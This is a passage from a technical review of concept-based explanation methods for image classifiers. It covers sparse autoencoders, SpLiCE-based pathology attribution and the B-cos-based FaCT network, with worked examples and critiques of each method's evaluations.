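*PURE* (2024) instead splits the filter. It assumes that each pattern reaches the filter through different units in the layers below. PURE runs a partial backward pass from the filter for each of the photographs that activate it most, and records the relevance of those lower units. It then clusters these records with k-means and treats each cluster as a separate virtual unit. In one example, this split a unit into one for hairy dogs and one for mazes. If the two patterns share most of their lower units, the clusters will overlap and the split will be less reliable.

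The opposite problem is a concept spread over several filters. In the skin-lesion network, at least three filters responded to plasters. A ranking of single filters divides the plaster's contribution among them, so each may look unimportant. CRP can add up the relevance of a group, but someone first has to notice that the filters belong together. Similar activations aren't enough to establish that, as the button filters for laptops and remote controls showed.

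Dreyer and colleagues note that the same scores work for directions that mix several filters. They used only single filters because these reproduce the layer's activations exactly, while methods such as NMF leave a residual. They consider it an open question which set of directions people would find easiest to understand.

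## Sparse codes fitted to a trained classifier

Matrix factorisation describes one class with a few dozen directions. A sparse autoencoder learns thousands of directions for a whole layer, often many more than the layer has filters, and describes each activation with only a few of them. Papers call these directions features. Researchers hope that each feature responds to a single pattern, so that cars and reptile scales, which share filter 350 in VGG-16, would each get their own feature. Researchers developed the technique for language models and later applied it to image networks.

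### Rebuilding an activation from a few features

Let $x$ be the vector of activations at one position in a layer. An encoder turns it into a list of feature strengths $z$, called the code, and a decoder rebuilds the activations from the code:

$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat{x}=W_{\text{dec}}z+b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature, and the columns form the dictionary. Training minimises the reconstruction error $\|x-\hat{x}\|^2$ while keeping most of $z$ at zero. Some autoencoders keep $z$ sparse by penalising the sum of the strengths, much like VEBI's lasso. TopK autoencoders keep the $K$ largest strengths and set the rest to zero. As in ICE, the difference $x-\hat{x}$ is the residual.

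Suppose a layer has two filters, and their activations at one place are 2.92 and 4.06. The dictionary has three directions: whiskers (1, 0), grass (0, 1) and fur (0.6, 0.8). The encoder takes the dot product of each direction with the activations, which gives 2.92 for whiskers, 4.06 for grass and 5 for fur. If the code is limited to one feature, the encoder keeps fur because it has the largest value, and the decoder returns 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4). The residual is (−0.08, 0.06), and its squared length is 0.04% of the activations' squared length.

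If two features are allowed, the whiskers and grass features could together reconstruct the activations exactly. The limit on active features therefore affects which concepts a user sees, even though the network's computation does not change.

### From a feature to a class score

Training this kind of autoencoder doesn't involve a class score. Its features, along with the photographs that activate them most and the maps of where they respond, therefore give only interpretation feedback or, at best, a location in the image. For this reason, *Why Fake?* (2026), which explains deepfake detectors, draws two maps. One marks where a concept is present, and the other shows how much it contributes to the class score.

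A gradient, a linear last layer or an ablation can connect a sparse feature to a class score. If the layer feeds a weighted sum, feature $j$ with activation $z_j$ and direction $d_j$ contributes $z_j\,(d_j\cdot w^c)$ to the score for class $c$, where $w^c$ is the class's weight vector, as in ICE. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) treats features as hypotheses to be tested by intervention. Strong activation is an unreliable substitute for such a test. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) studied language models and found that an activation-based probe implied little or no effect in about a third of the selected cases where the estimated effect of ablation was not negligible.

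One can also compute the contributions first and fit the autoencoder to them instead of to activations. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) did this on ImageNet. In intermediate layers, the resulting features covered the classes better than features fitted to activations.

### Eight features in an aircraft classifier

*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (Sharma, 2026) shows how far the effect of ablating a feature can diverge from what its appearance suggests. The classifier, a ConvNeXt-Tiny, sorts aircraft into 70 families with 92.2% accuracy. Its final 768 feature maps each have 7 by 7 positions, and Sharma trained a dictionary of 8,192 features on the activations at individual positions.

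Sharma hand-picked eight features whose strongest patches showed recognisable parts, such as landing gear, cabin windows or the struts between a biplane's wings. None responded only to one part, and the landing-gear features, for example, also responded to engines and the lower fuselage.

For each feature, Sharma took the 50 test patches that activated it most and blurred the photograph, either at the patch alone or over the 3 by 3 patches around it. In a separate test on the same patches, Sharma set the feature to zero in the sparse code, rebuilt the activations and ran the rest of the network. As controls, Sharma blurred a random place or zeroed a random feature.

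| Intervention | Fall in true class score | Same, random control | Labels changed | Same, random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur one patch | 0.478 | 0.080 | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Blur 3 by 3 patches | 4.503 | 1.074 | 22.0% | 4.5% |
| Zero the feature at one position | 0.007 | 0.000 | 0% | 0% |
| Zero the feature at all positions | 0.098 | 0.000 | 0% | 0% |

The features are most active in image regions that affect the classifier's label, but the features themselves contribute little to the class score. The most extreme example is the feature for flap track fairings, the pods under an airliner's wing. Blurring the area around its strongest patches changed 54% of the labels, while zeroing the feature everywhere lowered the class score by only 0.012. An explanation that read "A330, because of the flap track fairings" would point to an important region but name a feature that contributed almost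 nothing.

Sharma attributes the contrast to evidence being spread over many features, so that zeroing one underestimates the effect of the whole concept. This is plausible, and zeroing groups of related features would test it. But part of the contrast comes from the experiment's design. Blurring 9 of 49 patches hides nearly a fifth of the picture, including everything there that the feature doesn't respond to. The network also averages the 49 positions before classifying, so changing a single position has little effect on the result.

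The random control for zeroing is weak, as it was for VEBI, because most of the 8,192 features are presumably inactive on any given photograph, and zeroing an inactive feature changes nothing.

### Six features turned into a phrase

A person still has to name each feature by looking at its patches. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, 2025) automates this naming for single predictions. Its method, TEXTER, uses a TopK autoencoder that has eight times as many features as the layer has units and keeps 10% of the features active.

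TEXTER first scores every feature with Integrated Gradients, which tracks how the class score changes as the code goes from empty to the photograph's actual code. If the last layer is linear, this score is the feature's contribution to the class score. TEXTER keeps the six highest-scoring features and generates a synthetic image that activates them as strongly as possible. A trained linear map then converts this image's features into the space that the model CLIP uses for both images and text. TEXTER compares the result with 130 candidate phrases and returns the three best matches. A language model writes 100 of the phrases from the class name alone, and a model that sees the photograph writes the other 30.

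An older method, Text-To-Concept, translates the whole photograph instead of selecting features first. For one picture labelled "cat", it returned "cushions", while TEXTER returned "whisker spots". TEXTER can also explain a class that the network did not predict. When a network labelled a water snake "stick insect", the phrases for "stick insect" included "slender antennae", which suggests that the network mistook background twigs for parts of an insect.

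Yamauchi and colleagues checked the synthetic images by feeding 1,000 of them back to the networks and counting how often they predicted the original label. DINO is a way of training a network without labels.

| Network | Without autoencoder | With autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 92% | 80% |
| ResNet-50 | 92% | 83% |
| ResNet-50, DINO | 79% | 48% |
| Vision transformer | 11% | 99% |
| Vision transformer, DINO | 8% | 89% |

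The method needs the autoencoder to work in transformers, but adding it makes the results somewhat worse in convolutional networks. This fits the finding in *Network Dissection* that single convolutional filters are already fairly good concept detectors. However, a synthetic image of a typical cat, made without looking at the photograph, would also get the label "cat", so the test shows that the six features favour the class, but not that they are the reason for this particular prediction.

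The evidence for TEXTER's phrases is weaker. In the main comparison, they fit the synthetic images better than Text-To-Concept's phrases did, but TEXTER made those images. Text-To-Concept's phrases fit the original photographs better for all five networks. A more independent test used a segmentation program to find the image region matching each phrase, then deleted that region. With ResNet-50, the average class probability during deletion was 0.280 for TEXTER and 0.300 for phrases picked at random from the same bank (lower is better). With the DINO ResNet-50, the gap was larger, at 0.288 against 0.338.

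Some phrases describe things a photograph can hardly show, such as "burrowing behavior" for a box turtle. Yamauchi and colleagues take these phrases as a sign that transformers use context, but it seems at least as likely that CLIP associates the words with turtles. Yamauchi and colleagues concede that a plausible description may not match the evidence the classifier used, and that TEXTER can't return a phrase missing from its bank.

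### Dense, truncated and sparse attribution in pathology

Another way to get readable features is to start from words. Lazard, Bouzid and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse concept attribution for histomorphological hypothesis generation from whole-slide classifiers*, don't train an autoencoder. Their dictionary consists of 989 pathology terms, each represented by the vector that a pathology version of CLIP assigns to it. They solve for the code directly, with a method called SpLiCE:

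$$u=\arg\min_{u\ge 0}\|\tilde{C}u-\tilde{z}\|_2^2+2\lambda\|u\|_1$$

Here $\tilde{z}$ is the image's vector and the columns of $\tilde{C}$ are the terms, after centring and rescaling. The simpler, dense alternative scores every term by its similarity to the image. Near-synonyms then all score highly, along with many unrelated terms. In the sparse code, terms compete. Once "necrosis" has accounted for a part of the vector, a near-synonym has little left to explain. (Like VEBI's regression, this may keep the wrong one of two near-duplicates.)

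The classifiers work on tissue scans so large that software cuts them into thousands of tiles. Lazard and colleagues turned each classifier's average contributions for a class into a short text and compared it with a reference approved by a pathologist. A language model scored the match by F1, which combines the share of correct claims with the share of known signs that the text includes. On 47 explanations, the language model's scores correlated at 0.87 with a pathologist's.

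Over 11 classes, dense attribution reached an F1 of 0.11, indistinguishable from the 0.09 for random terms. Keeping only the 25 most similar terms per tile raised it to 0.31, and a sparse code of about the same size reached 0.47. A separate classifier was trained on each version's codes, so the scores reflect differences between the classifiers as well as the explanations. With dense scores, a classifier can reach the right label through spurious terms.

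Their preferred method, SCOPE, leaves the classifier alone. The classifier combines the tile vectors into one weighted average $z$ for the whole slide, and SCOPE decomposes only this average. It scored 0.50, about the same as the tile-by-tile version, and took 5.5 milliseconds per slide instead of 66.5 seconds. The last layer is linear, so the log-odds of the class split exactly:

$$\ell=\sum_k u_k\,(\tilde{c}_k\cdot w)+\rho+b,\qquad \rho=(z-\tilde{C}u)\cdot w$$

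As in ICE's formula, each term in the sum is one concept's contribution, and $\rho$ is the contribution of everything the concepts don't capture. This split provides explanation feedback for a single slide, but it would be just as exact if the code were random.

The most common error was assigning a concept that doesn't belong in the organ under study. One cause is the vocabulary space, where "clear nucleus" and "corp rond" have nearly identical vectors but different meanings. With two other pathology models, the F1 fell to 0.27 and 0.22, though classification remained good.

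Like IoU for heatmaps, F1 measures an explanation's agreement with a reference rather than with the classifier, so an accurate explanation would score lower if the classifier had relied on a staining artefact.

### Testing what a feature responds to

A feature's contribution can be correct and still mislead if the feature doesn't mean what its name suggests. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) test whether such names are accurate. They trained autoencoders on the outputs of two image models, CLIP and DINOv2, for CUB's bird photographs and COCO's everyday scenes. For each annotated attribute, such as a cone-shaped bill, they looked for the feature active on the photographs labelled with it.

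Often no single feature fits a concept, because the autoencoder has split the concept across several. Klotz and colleagues therefore build a group of up to three features. They pick the best-matching feature, remove the photographs it already covers, and look for another feature that fits the rest. The concept counts as present if any feature in the group is active. This suits a concept that comes in variants, but it can't require two features to be active together. Their motivating example is "striped belly" split into a feature for stripes and one for bellies, but a group that fires on either would also fire on striped wings.

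A feature can match an attribute only because the two often occur together, so the second step tests the match by changing the image. An image generator changed one attribute of a bird, such as replacing a solid breast with a spotted one, or removed one kind of object from a scene. After filtering, 2,933 pairs of original and edited images remained for birds and 2,534 for scenes. TAPAScore rises when the features matched to an added attribute switch on and those matched to a removed attribute switch off.

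Larger dictionaries often matched the annotations better but responded worse to the edits. For TopK autoencoders on CLIP's bird vectors, the match improved as the dictionary grew to 2,048 features, while the response to edits peaked at a smaller size and then fell sharply. Klotz and colleagues recommend moderately sized dictionaries.

Some labels did not accurately describe what the features responded to. The feature matched to "sports ball" responded to tennis scenes, including one without a visible ball. The group for "orange upperparts" responded to orange plumage anywhere on the bird. For "purple underparts", which is rare in CUB, none of the four photographs with the strongest responses showed the attribute.

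On birds, the edits also changed features matched to untouched attributes in about 21% of cases, which Klotz and colleagues consider low. The image generator may have caused some of those changes, since a blind recheck rejected about a tenth of the bird pairs that had passed the automatic filter.

TAPAScore fell to nearly zero for an untrained autoencoder, while several established measures hardly changed. This is reassuring, but an untrained autoencoder is a mild test. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used tougher baselines that fix only the directions or the activation patterns at random values. These nearly equalled fully trained autoencoders on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and on causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). TAPAScore would need to separate trained autoencoders from these baselines before it could count as strong evidence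 that the learned directions matter.

The position where a feature fires can also mislead, because a vision transformer moves information between patches and a feature may fire far from what triggered it. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) describes a "despair" feature that was most active on a patch of bare floor. Tracing relevance back from the feature to the pixels, much as CRP does, pointed to spilled pills instead. For features that fire in the same places, such as a colour and a texture, *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) changes one feature at a time and reconstructs the image to see what differs.

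### From patches to a whole image

Transformers keep separate vectors for each patch and for the whole image. In *Local-Global Sparse Autoencoders for Multiscale Interpretability in Vision Models*, Benou and Riklin Raviv (2026) train one autoencoder on each kind of vector, then learn a table of links between the two sets of features. For example, an image-level feature for "street" might link to patch-level features for cars, road and crosswalk. The links can't be negative, and in the network built on CLIP about 99.5% of them are zero.

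A new linear layer classifies the image using only the image-level features, so each feature's contribution to the class score is exact. The relevance of patch-level feature $j$ to image-level feature $i$ is the link $\mathcal{C}_{ij}$ times the average activation of $j$. A user can therefore trace a label to an image-level concept and then to regions of the photograph.

On photographs with annotated parts, the links recovered known relations, such as birds having wings, with an F1 of 0.893, compared with 0.714 for links based on how often features occur together. With DINOv2 in place of CLIP, the F1 scores were 0.741 and 0.526, respectively.

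Benou and Riklin Raviv also suppressed single patch-level features inside the matching part of the object. For "snake body", this lowered the probability of the predicted class by 16.7% on average, while suppressing random features had almost no effect. This experiment measures something different from the aircraft experiment, so the results aren't directly comparable, even though this one looks far better. Sharma ran the classifier's own remaining layers, whereas here the change passes through the learned links and bypasses the transformer layers that combine patches into an image vector. The drop is therefore an estimate based on the links, which account for only about 80% of the variation in the image-level features.

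### The part the code leaves out

As with ICE, even a small residual can affect the prediction. In the two-filter example, the residual determines the label if the weights are 5 and 1 for "cat" and 1 and 4 for "lynx".

| Part of the activations | Contribution to cat | Contribution to lynx |
|---|---|---|
| Fur | 19.00 | 19.00 |
| Residual | −0.34 | 0.16 |
| **Class score** | **18.66** | **19.16** |

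The network answers "lynx" because of the residual, since fur supports both classes equally.

Real residuals are usually larger. For DINOv2 with a dictionary of 8,192 features, *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) reports residuals of 0.39 with 32 active features and 0.30 with 128, where zero means perfect reconstruction. Part of this loss is avoidable. In language models, *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) found that the residuals of general-purpose autoencoders still contained linear structure that the dictionary could have captured, and that autoencoders trained on a single domain left less of it. Some training procedures, such as the one in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), assign unused features to the residual.

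Sharma's autoencoder captures 99.78% of the variance in the activations. The ablations measure each drop relative to the reconstructed activations, not the original ones, so that reconstruction error isn't mistaken for the effect of a feature. But this can't show whether the residual, the part of the activations that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct, affects the prediction. TEXTER computes its contributions from the reconstructed activations and ignores the residual, so in the example it would attribute the "lynx" prediction to fur.

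A direct check is to run the rest of the network on the rebuilt activations and compare its outputs with the originals, as *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (2026) does for language models. Lazard and colleagues did this for their slide classifiers. Dropping $\rho$ lowered the area under the ROC curve, which measures how well a classifier ranks positive cases above negative ones, by only 2 points on average. But it also shifted the scores, and for some tasks accuracy at the usual threshold changed substantially. The concepts preserve most of the ranking between slides but not always the label of a particular slide. An explanation of a single prediction should therefore list $\rho$ beside the concepts, so that a user can see when it outweighs them.

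Benou and Riklin Raviv avoid the problem at the last step by using a new layer that doesn't receive the residual. Its ImageNet accuracy is 78.4%, compared with 80.2% for a linear layer on CLIP's full vector. The explanation is complete for the new classifier, but it doesn't explain the classifier that used the full vector.

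## FaCT: a network whose concept contributions add up to the class score

Benou and Riklin Raviv kept the residual out of the decision by training a new last layer that receives only the sparse features. *FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) instead places a sparse autoencoder inside the network and passes only its reconstruction to the layers above, so the residual can't affect the label. The network's other layers are of an unusual type called B-cos, which makes it possible to divide a class score exactly among the concepts, and a concept's activation exactly among the pixels.

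### B-cos layers: weights that depend on the image

An ordinary unit multiplies its inputs by its weights and adds the products. The result equals the length of the input vector times the length of the weight vector times the cosine of the angle between them. The layer introduced in *B-cos Networks* (Böhle, Fritz and Schiele, 2022) gives the angle more influence:

$$\text{B-cos}(x;w)=\hat{w}^\top x\;|\cos(x,\hat{w})|^{B-1}$$

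Here $\hat{w}$ is the weight vector rescaled to length 1, and $B$ is a number fixed before training. With $B=1$ the unit computes an ordinary weighted sum. With $B=2$ its output shrinks whenever the input and the weights point in different directions. For example, the input (3, 4) has length 5. With $B=2$, a unit whose weights (0.6, 0.8) point in the same direction as the input returns 5. A unit with weights (0, 1) has a weighted sum of 4 and a cosine of 0.8, so it returns 3.2.

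The output cannot exceed the length of the input, and it reaches that limit only when the input and the weights point in the same direction. Training rewards a high score for the correct class, so it turns the weights towards patterns typical of that class.

For any one input, the cosine is just a number, and the unit can absorb it into its weights. The unit with weights (0, 1) acts on the input (3, 4) exactly like a linear unit with weights (0, 0.8). Every layer then becomes a matrix that depends on its input, and multiplying the matrices gives a single matrix for the whole network:

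$$f(x)=\tilde{W}_L\cdots\tilde{W}_2\,\tilde{W}_1\,x=W(x)\,x$$

The row of $W(x)$ for a class holds one weight for each pixel value in the image. Multiplying each pixel value by its weight gives its contribution, and these contributions add up to the class score.

ReLU networks can be rewritten in much the same way, but their weights for a given input don't generally line up with that input, as *B-cos GNNs* (2026) points out. Most ReLU networks also add constants, called biases, which don't belong to any pixel. *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* (Böhle, Singh and colleagues, 2023) found that biases made up most of the gap between the two highest-scoring classes in one small network with batch normalisation, a standard layer that rescales activations. B-cos networks therefore have no biases, and they encode each pixel as six numbers, the three colour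 values and 1 minus each value, because a black pixel would otherwise be all zeros and could never contribute.

How much accuracy a B-cos network loses depends on its design and training. With a standard training schedule, the B-cos version of ResNet-50 reached 75.9% on ImageNet, 0.2 points below the ordinary network, and the largest drop among 11 convolutional networks was 2.0 points. With a longer schedule tuned for ConvNeXt, the B-cos ConvNeXt-Tiny lost 5.0 points.

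To test the heatmaps, Böhle and colleagues tiled nine pictures of different classes into a grid and measured how much of the positive heat for each class fell on the picture of that class. The share was 90.2% for the B-cos ResNet-50's own heatmaps. With Integrated Gradients, it was 57.5% on the same network and 26.9% on an ordinary ResNet-50. The B-cos heatmaps mark locations without identifying concepts, which FaCT adds.

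### Deriving the two sums

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues took trained B-cos networks, kept their weights fixed, and fitted a TopK autoencoder to the activations of one layer. The dictionary has 8,192 or 16,384 concepts shared by all classes, and in most versions 16 or 32 of them can be active at any position. They sampled training examples more often from positions that contributed strongly to the predicted class. This should keep the dictionary from using concepts to represent large patterns that don't affect the label, a weakness of ordinary NMF.

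Let $u_{k,p}$ be the strength of concept $k$ at position $p$ and $v_k$ its direction. The autoencoder replaces the activations at $p$ with $\sum_k u_{k,p}\,v_k$. The layers above are all B-cos layers, so for this picture they act on the rebuilt activations as a weighted sum, with a weight vector $\tilde{w}^c_p$ for class $c$ at each position. Substituting one into the other and adding over positions first gives

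$$S_c=\sum_p \tilde{w}^c_p\cdot\sum_k u_{k,p}\,v_k=\sum_k\Big[\sum_p u_{k,p}\,(\tilde{w}^c_p\cdot v_k)\Big]$$

The term in brackets is the contribution of concept $k$. The formula is ICE's without the residual and the constant, and its weights change from picture to picture.

The second sum runs from a concept down to the pixels. The encoder computes $e_k\cdot F_p$, where $F_p$ holds the original activations at position $p$ and $e_k$ is the encoder's weight vector for the concept. It then either keeps the result or sets it to zero. Keeping and zeroing amount to multiplying by a number $m_{k,p}$ that is 1 or 0. The encoder has no bias, and the B-cos layers below make $F_p$ a weighted sum of the pixels $x_q$, with weights $\tilde{W}_{pq}$. The concept's total activation is therefore

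$$\sum_p u_{k,p}=\sum_q\Big[\sum_p m_{k,p}\;e_k^\top\tilde{W}_{pq}\Big]x_q$$

Each term of the outer sum is one pixel's contribution, and together the terms form the concept's heatmap. This heatmap has the photograph's resolution and is computed from the network's arithmetic, whereas ProtoPNet and ICE enlarge a coarse grid to the size of the photograph.

Because the derivation works between any two layers, FaCT can also explain a concept in terms of concepts from earlier layers. For a school bus, an early "yellow" concept contributed 4.3% of the class score, and an early "curve" concept contributed 2.9% of the activation of a later "wheel" concept.

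The heatmaps in the paper would fail the class-swap check because they show a concept's activation, which doesn't depend on any class. The appendix derives a heatmap of the concept's contribution, which does depend on the class, by weighting each position by $\tilde{w}^c_p\cdot v_k$. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues found no visible difference between the two kinds of heatmap and showed activations throughout, so the numbers in their figures, rather than the heatmaps, give the reason for the label.

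### A basketball photograph labelled "volleyball"

A FaCT version of DenseNet-121 labelled a photograph of basketball players "volleyball". The ordinary B-cos heatmaps for basketball and volleyball didn't make the reason clear. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues divided both class scores among the concepts in the last block and compared the largest contributions.

Four concepts contributed to both "basketball" and "volleyball", responding to balls, jerseys, men in sports shirts, and limbs. A fifth contributed only to "volleyball" and a sixth only to "basketball". The two classes can be compared this way because all classes share one dictionary. CRAFT, which extracts concepts separately for each class, found something like a floor for each sport, but its output does not indicate that the two floors are the same concept.

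The shared concepts explain why both classes scored high, but not why volleyball scored higher. The figure gives each contribution as a percentage of the class's total positive contribution, and the two totals differ, so the percentages can't be compared directly between classes. For example, if the ball supplies 20% of 10 points for volleyball and 25% of 8 points for basketball, it adds 2 points to each and favours neither. Subtracting each concept's contribution to basketball from its contribution to volleyball, in points, would show how much of volleyball's lead comes from that concept. A concept that contributes to both classes could still account for the lead.

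The exclusive concepts are also limited as explanations. CLIP-Dissect, an automatic naming program, labeled them "volleyball" and "basketball". A "volleyball" concept does little to justify a prediction of volleyball unless its example pictures show something more specific.

### Accuracy and consistency

Predicting from the reconstruction makes FaCT less accurate than the B-cos network it was built from. The loss on ImageNet was less than 3% across ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer, with the autoencoder at different depths. FaCT also adds little computation, under 0.2 milliseconds per picture for DenseNet-121.

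To find out whether a concept responds to the same thing in different pictures, researchers usually compare its heatmap with hand-drawn masks of object parts. But nobody had marked a ship's mast or the white blaze on a dog's face, and FaCT has concepts for both. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues therefore devised the C²-score, which uses the image model DINOv2 in place of masks. DINOv2 supplies a vector for every pixel. Averaging these vectors, weighted by the concept's heatmap, gives one vector $\mathcal{E}_k(I)$ that describes what concept $k$ marked in picture $I$. The consistency of the concept is the weighted average similarity between pictures:

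$$\text{Consistency}_k=\sum_{I\neq J}s_{k,I}\,s_{k,J}\cos\big(\mathcal{E}_k(I),\mathcal{E}_k(J)\big)$$

where $s_{k,I}$ is picture $I$'s share of the concept's total activation. The C²-score is the average over all concepts minus the consistency of random heatmaps. The subtraction matters a great deal. Random heatmaps scored 0.0005 on pictures from all of ImageNet but 0.40 on pictures from a single class, so without it any class-specific method would look consistent.

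In the last block of ResNet-50, FaCT's concepts scored 0.37, compared with 0.09 for the B-cos network's own filters. In the third of DenseNet-121's four blocks, the score rose from 0.11 to 0.39. On the bird photographs of CUB, it rose from 0.32 to 0.58 in the last block of ResNet-34, while accuracy fell by less than 1%.

FaCT's concepts also scored as more consistent than those of CRAFT and CRP, but the heatmaps affect that comparison as well as the concepts. CRAFT's heatmaps are enlarged grids that spill onto neighbouring objects, which lowers the consistency score even if the concept is sound. The comparison with B-cos filters is more reliable because both methods use the same kind of heatmap. None of these consistency scores involves a class score, so they measure interpretation feedback, not whether the concepts explain a label.

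### Deleting concepts

In a deletion test on 400 ImageNet images, Parchami-Araghi and colleagues removed concepts in order of contribution, from highest to lowest, and tracked the predicted class's score and the overall accuracy. Both fell faster than when they ordered the concepts by saliency or Sobol indices, especially in early layers.

Both baselines were weaker than they could have been. Saliency uses only the gradient, so it doesn't account for how active a concept is. The Sobol indices had to cover thousands of concepts instead of CRAFT's few per class. They were estimated much more coarsely than in CRAFT, with 4 sampling designs instead of 32, and still needed more than 32,000 runs of the network per image. The researchers rightly point out that such indices don't scale to large dictionaries, but a noisy estimate is still a weak baseline. Activation times gradient would have been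 a stronger one, and it needs only a single backward pass.

Deletion tests are also only an indirect measure of faithfulness. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* notes that heatmap methods with strong results on such indirect measures have later failed sanity checks. Indirect evidence is less necessary for FaCT than for most methods, because its concept contributions add up exactly to the class score. The deletion test is still useful for checking whether removing the concepts with large contributions matters.

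### Thirty-eight volunteers

For the user study, Parchami-Araghi and colleagues drew 100 early and 100 late concepts at random from DenseNet-121, along with 30 early and 30 late B-cos filters for comparison. For each concept or filter, volunteers saw the ten pictures that activated it most and rated its interpretability from 1 to 5. Each FaCT concept appeared in two versions, with and without heatmaps, and no volunteer saw both.

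The volunteers found FaCT's concepts far more interpretable than the filters in both early and late layers. Heatmaps helped most in early layers, where they raised ratings by about half a point on average. This makes sense, because ten photographs that share a small upward curve may have nothing else in common. With heatmaps, the rating for that curve concept rose by 2.5 points, and the rating for a background concept rose by 3.0.

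Those two gains are less certain than they look. The 38 people were split into ten groups, so about four people rated each version of a concept. The plot of the heatmaps' effect also includes only concepts whose average rating was 2.5 or less without heatmaps. Some of those averages were low by chance, and a second group would probably have rated those concepts higher even without heatmaps. I trust the comparison with the filters more because it doesn't select concepts by their ratings.

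The ratings measure whether people felt they understood a concept. The C²-score's ranking of the late concepts agreed fairly well with them, correlating positively with each of the 38 volunteers' ratings and above 0.7 for 20 of them. But the volunteers didn't have to pick out the concept in a new picture, as participants did for ICE and ConEx, or predict the network's label.

### An exact sum is one of several

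FaCT's central claim, that its concept contributions add up to the class score, is true. This means no part of the score is missing from the contributions, but it doesn't establish how much each concept mattered.

The weights depend on the input, which complicates crediting the concepts. Suppose the rebuilt activations consist of jersey with strength 3 and ball with strength 4, each along its own axis. A B-cos unit with weights (0.6, 0.8) computes the volleyball score, and another with weights (0, 1) computes the basketball score. Both use $B=2$. These are the two units from the first example, so the scores are 5 and 3.2. The table compares three ways of crediting the concepts.

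| Class | Concept | FaCT's contribution | Activation times gradient | Fall in score when removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volleyball | Jersey | 1.80 | 1.80 | 2.44 |
| Volleyball | Ball | 3.20 | 3.20 | 3.92 |
| Basketball | Jersey | 0.00 | −1.15 | −0.80 |
| Basketball | Ball | 3.20 | 4.35 | 3.20 |

FaCT's rule gives the jersey concept a contribution of zero to the basketball score. But removing the concept raises the score from 3.2 to 4, because the remaining input points in the same direction as the unit's weights, which increases the cosine between them. FaCT's rule leaves out this effect because it treats the cosine as fixed.

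Activation times gradient does include it, and its contributions to basketball also add up to 3.2, so two different divisions of the same score are both exact. Users of LRP have to choose a propagation rule. B-cos networks come with one, but that rule is still a choice. The deletion test suggests that it ranks concepts well in practice. The sizes of the contributions haven't been tested, and a user shouldn't read "1.8 points" as "the score would be 1.8 points lower without the concept".

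The explanation also depends on the choice of dictionary. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues trained autoencoders on the same layer with different limits on how many concepts could be active. The resulting dictionaries scored only 0.70 to 0.76 on a similarity measure where 1 means identical, so each would give a complete explanation of the same picture in partly different terms.

### Contributions that go to every picture

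A contribution can also be correct but uninformative. Böhle and colleagues found that the heatmaps of a B-cos ResNet-18 kept marking the top edge of the photograph, whatever the photograph showed. The network had no bias terms, so it had learnt to use the edge, which every picture has, to add a large positive amount to the score of every class. It then used the object to subtract from the scores of the wrong classes. The heatmaps were accurate, but someone asking why the network predicted "bird" would have been shown the edge of the photograph.

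Subtracting the average over all classes removed the edge from the heatmaps, as expected for an amount that every class receives. Böhle and colleagues preferred to change the training targets so that training no longer rewarded very low scores for the wrong classes. The new heatmaps concentrated on the objects.

Deleting just a few of FaCT's concepts in the early layers of both convolutional networks made accuracy collapse. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues traced this to a small set of concepts that were active in every picture. They suspect that these concepts represent the average activation, because an autoencoder without biases has no other way to store it. When they repeated the test without deleting these concepts, accuracy no longer collapsed, and ranking concepts by FaCT's contributions still gave the steepest fall in accuracy.

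An "always-on" concept seems to act as the bias that the design removed. It can make the largest contribution to a label without distinguishing this picture from any other. A display of FaCT's explanations should at least flag such concepts, or compare each contribution with its average for the class, as PCX does for relevance.

### Which network the explanation describes

The concept contributions add up to the class score in the network with the autoencoder, but not in the B-cos network that Parchami-Araghi and colleagues started from, let alone in an ordinary ResNet-50. A hospital that already uses a conventional classifier therefore can't explain that classifier's predictions this way. It would have to switch to the new network and accept that network's mistakes.

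The two networks may also disagree on a larger share of images than the difference in their accuracy. If the autoencoder makes 5% of the labels wrong and corrects another 3%, accuracy falls by only 2 points, but at least 8% of the labels change. None of this matters to someone willing to deploy FaCT itself, because the explained network then produces the predictions.

For transformers, even the pixel contributions don't add up to the whole output. A vision transformer adds a position code to each patch so that later layers can use the patch's location. Böhle and colleagues acknowledge that part of the output comes from these codes rather than from the image. FaCT's transformer is one of their networks, so its heatmaps presumably omit that part too.

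### Grid patterns in chest X-rays

Exact heatmaps can be hard to read as well. In *Faithful, Interpretable Chest X-ray Diagnosis with Anti-Aliased B-cos Networks*, Kleinmann, Agnihotri and Keuper (2025) trained B-cos networks to detect pneumonia and other conditions, and found that a grid pattern made the heatmaps unsuitable for clinical use. The cause is the stride of the convolutions, which also produced the grids in VEBI's drawings. A filter that moves two positions at a time samples the picture too coarsely to capture fine detail. The detail then shows up as a false pattern, which is called aliasing.

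VEBI corrected the heatmap, which then departed slightly from the network's computation. The same fix would defeat the purpose of a B-cos network, whose heatmap is meant to be exact, so Kleinmann and colleagues changed the network instead. Their filters move one position at a time, and a separate step then smooths the result and keeps every second value. The smoothing is either a small blur (BlurPool) or direct removal of the high frequencies (FLCPooling). The changed network no longer aliases, and the heatmap still matches its computation exactly.

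The 2025 version of the paper reports that FLCPooling always gave the best match between heatmaps and the boxes that mark disease. A later version has fuller tables with more mixed results, but they use a related filter called ASAP instead of FLCPooling. RSNA is a pneumonia data set, and VinBig covers 14 chest conditions. Precision is the share of positive heat that falls inside the boxes, and all figures are percentages.

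| Network | RSNA: IoU | RSNA: precision | VinBig: IoU | VinBig: precision | VinBig: area under ROC curve |
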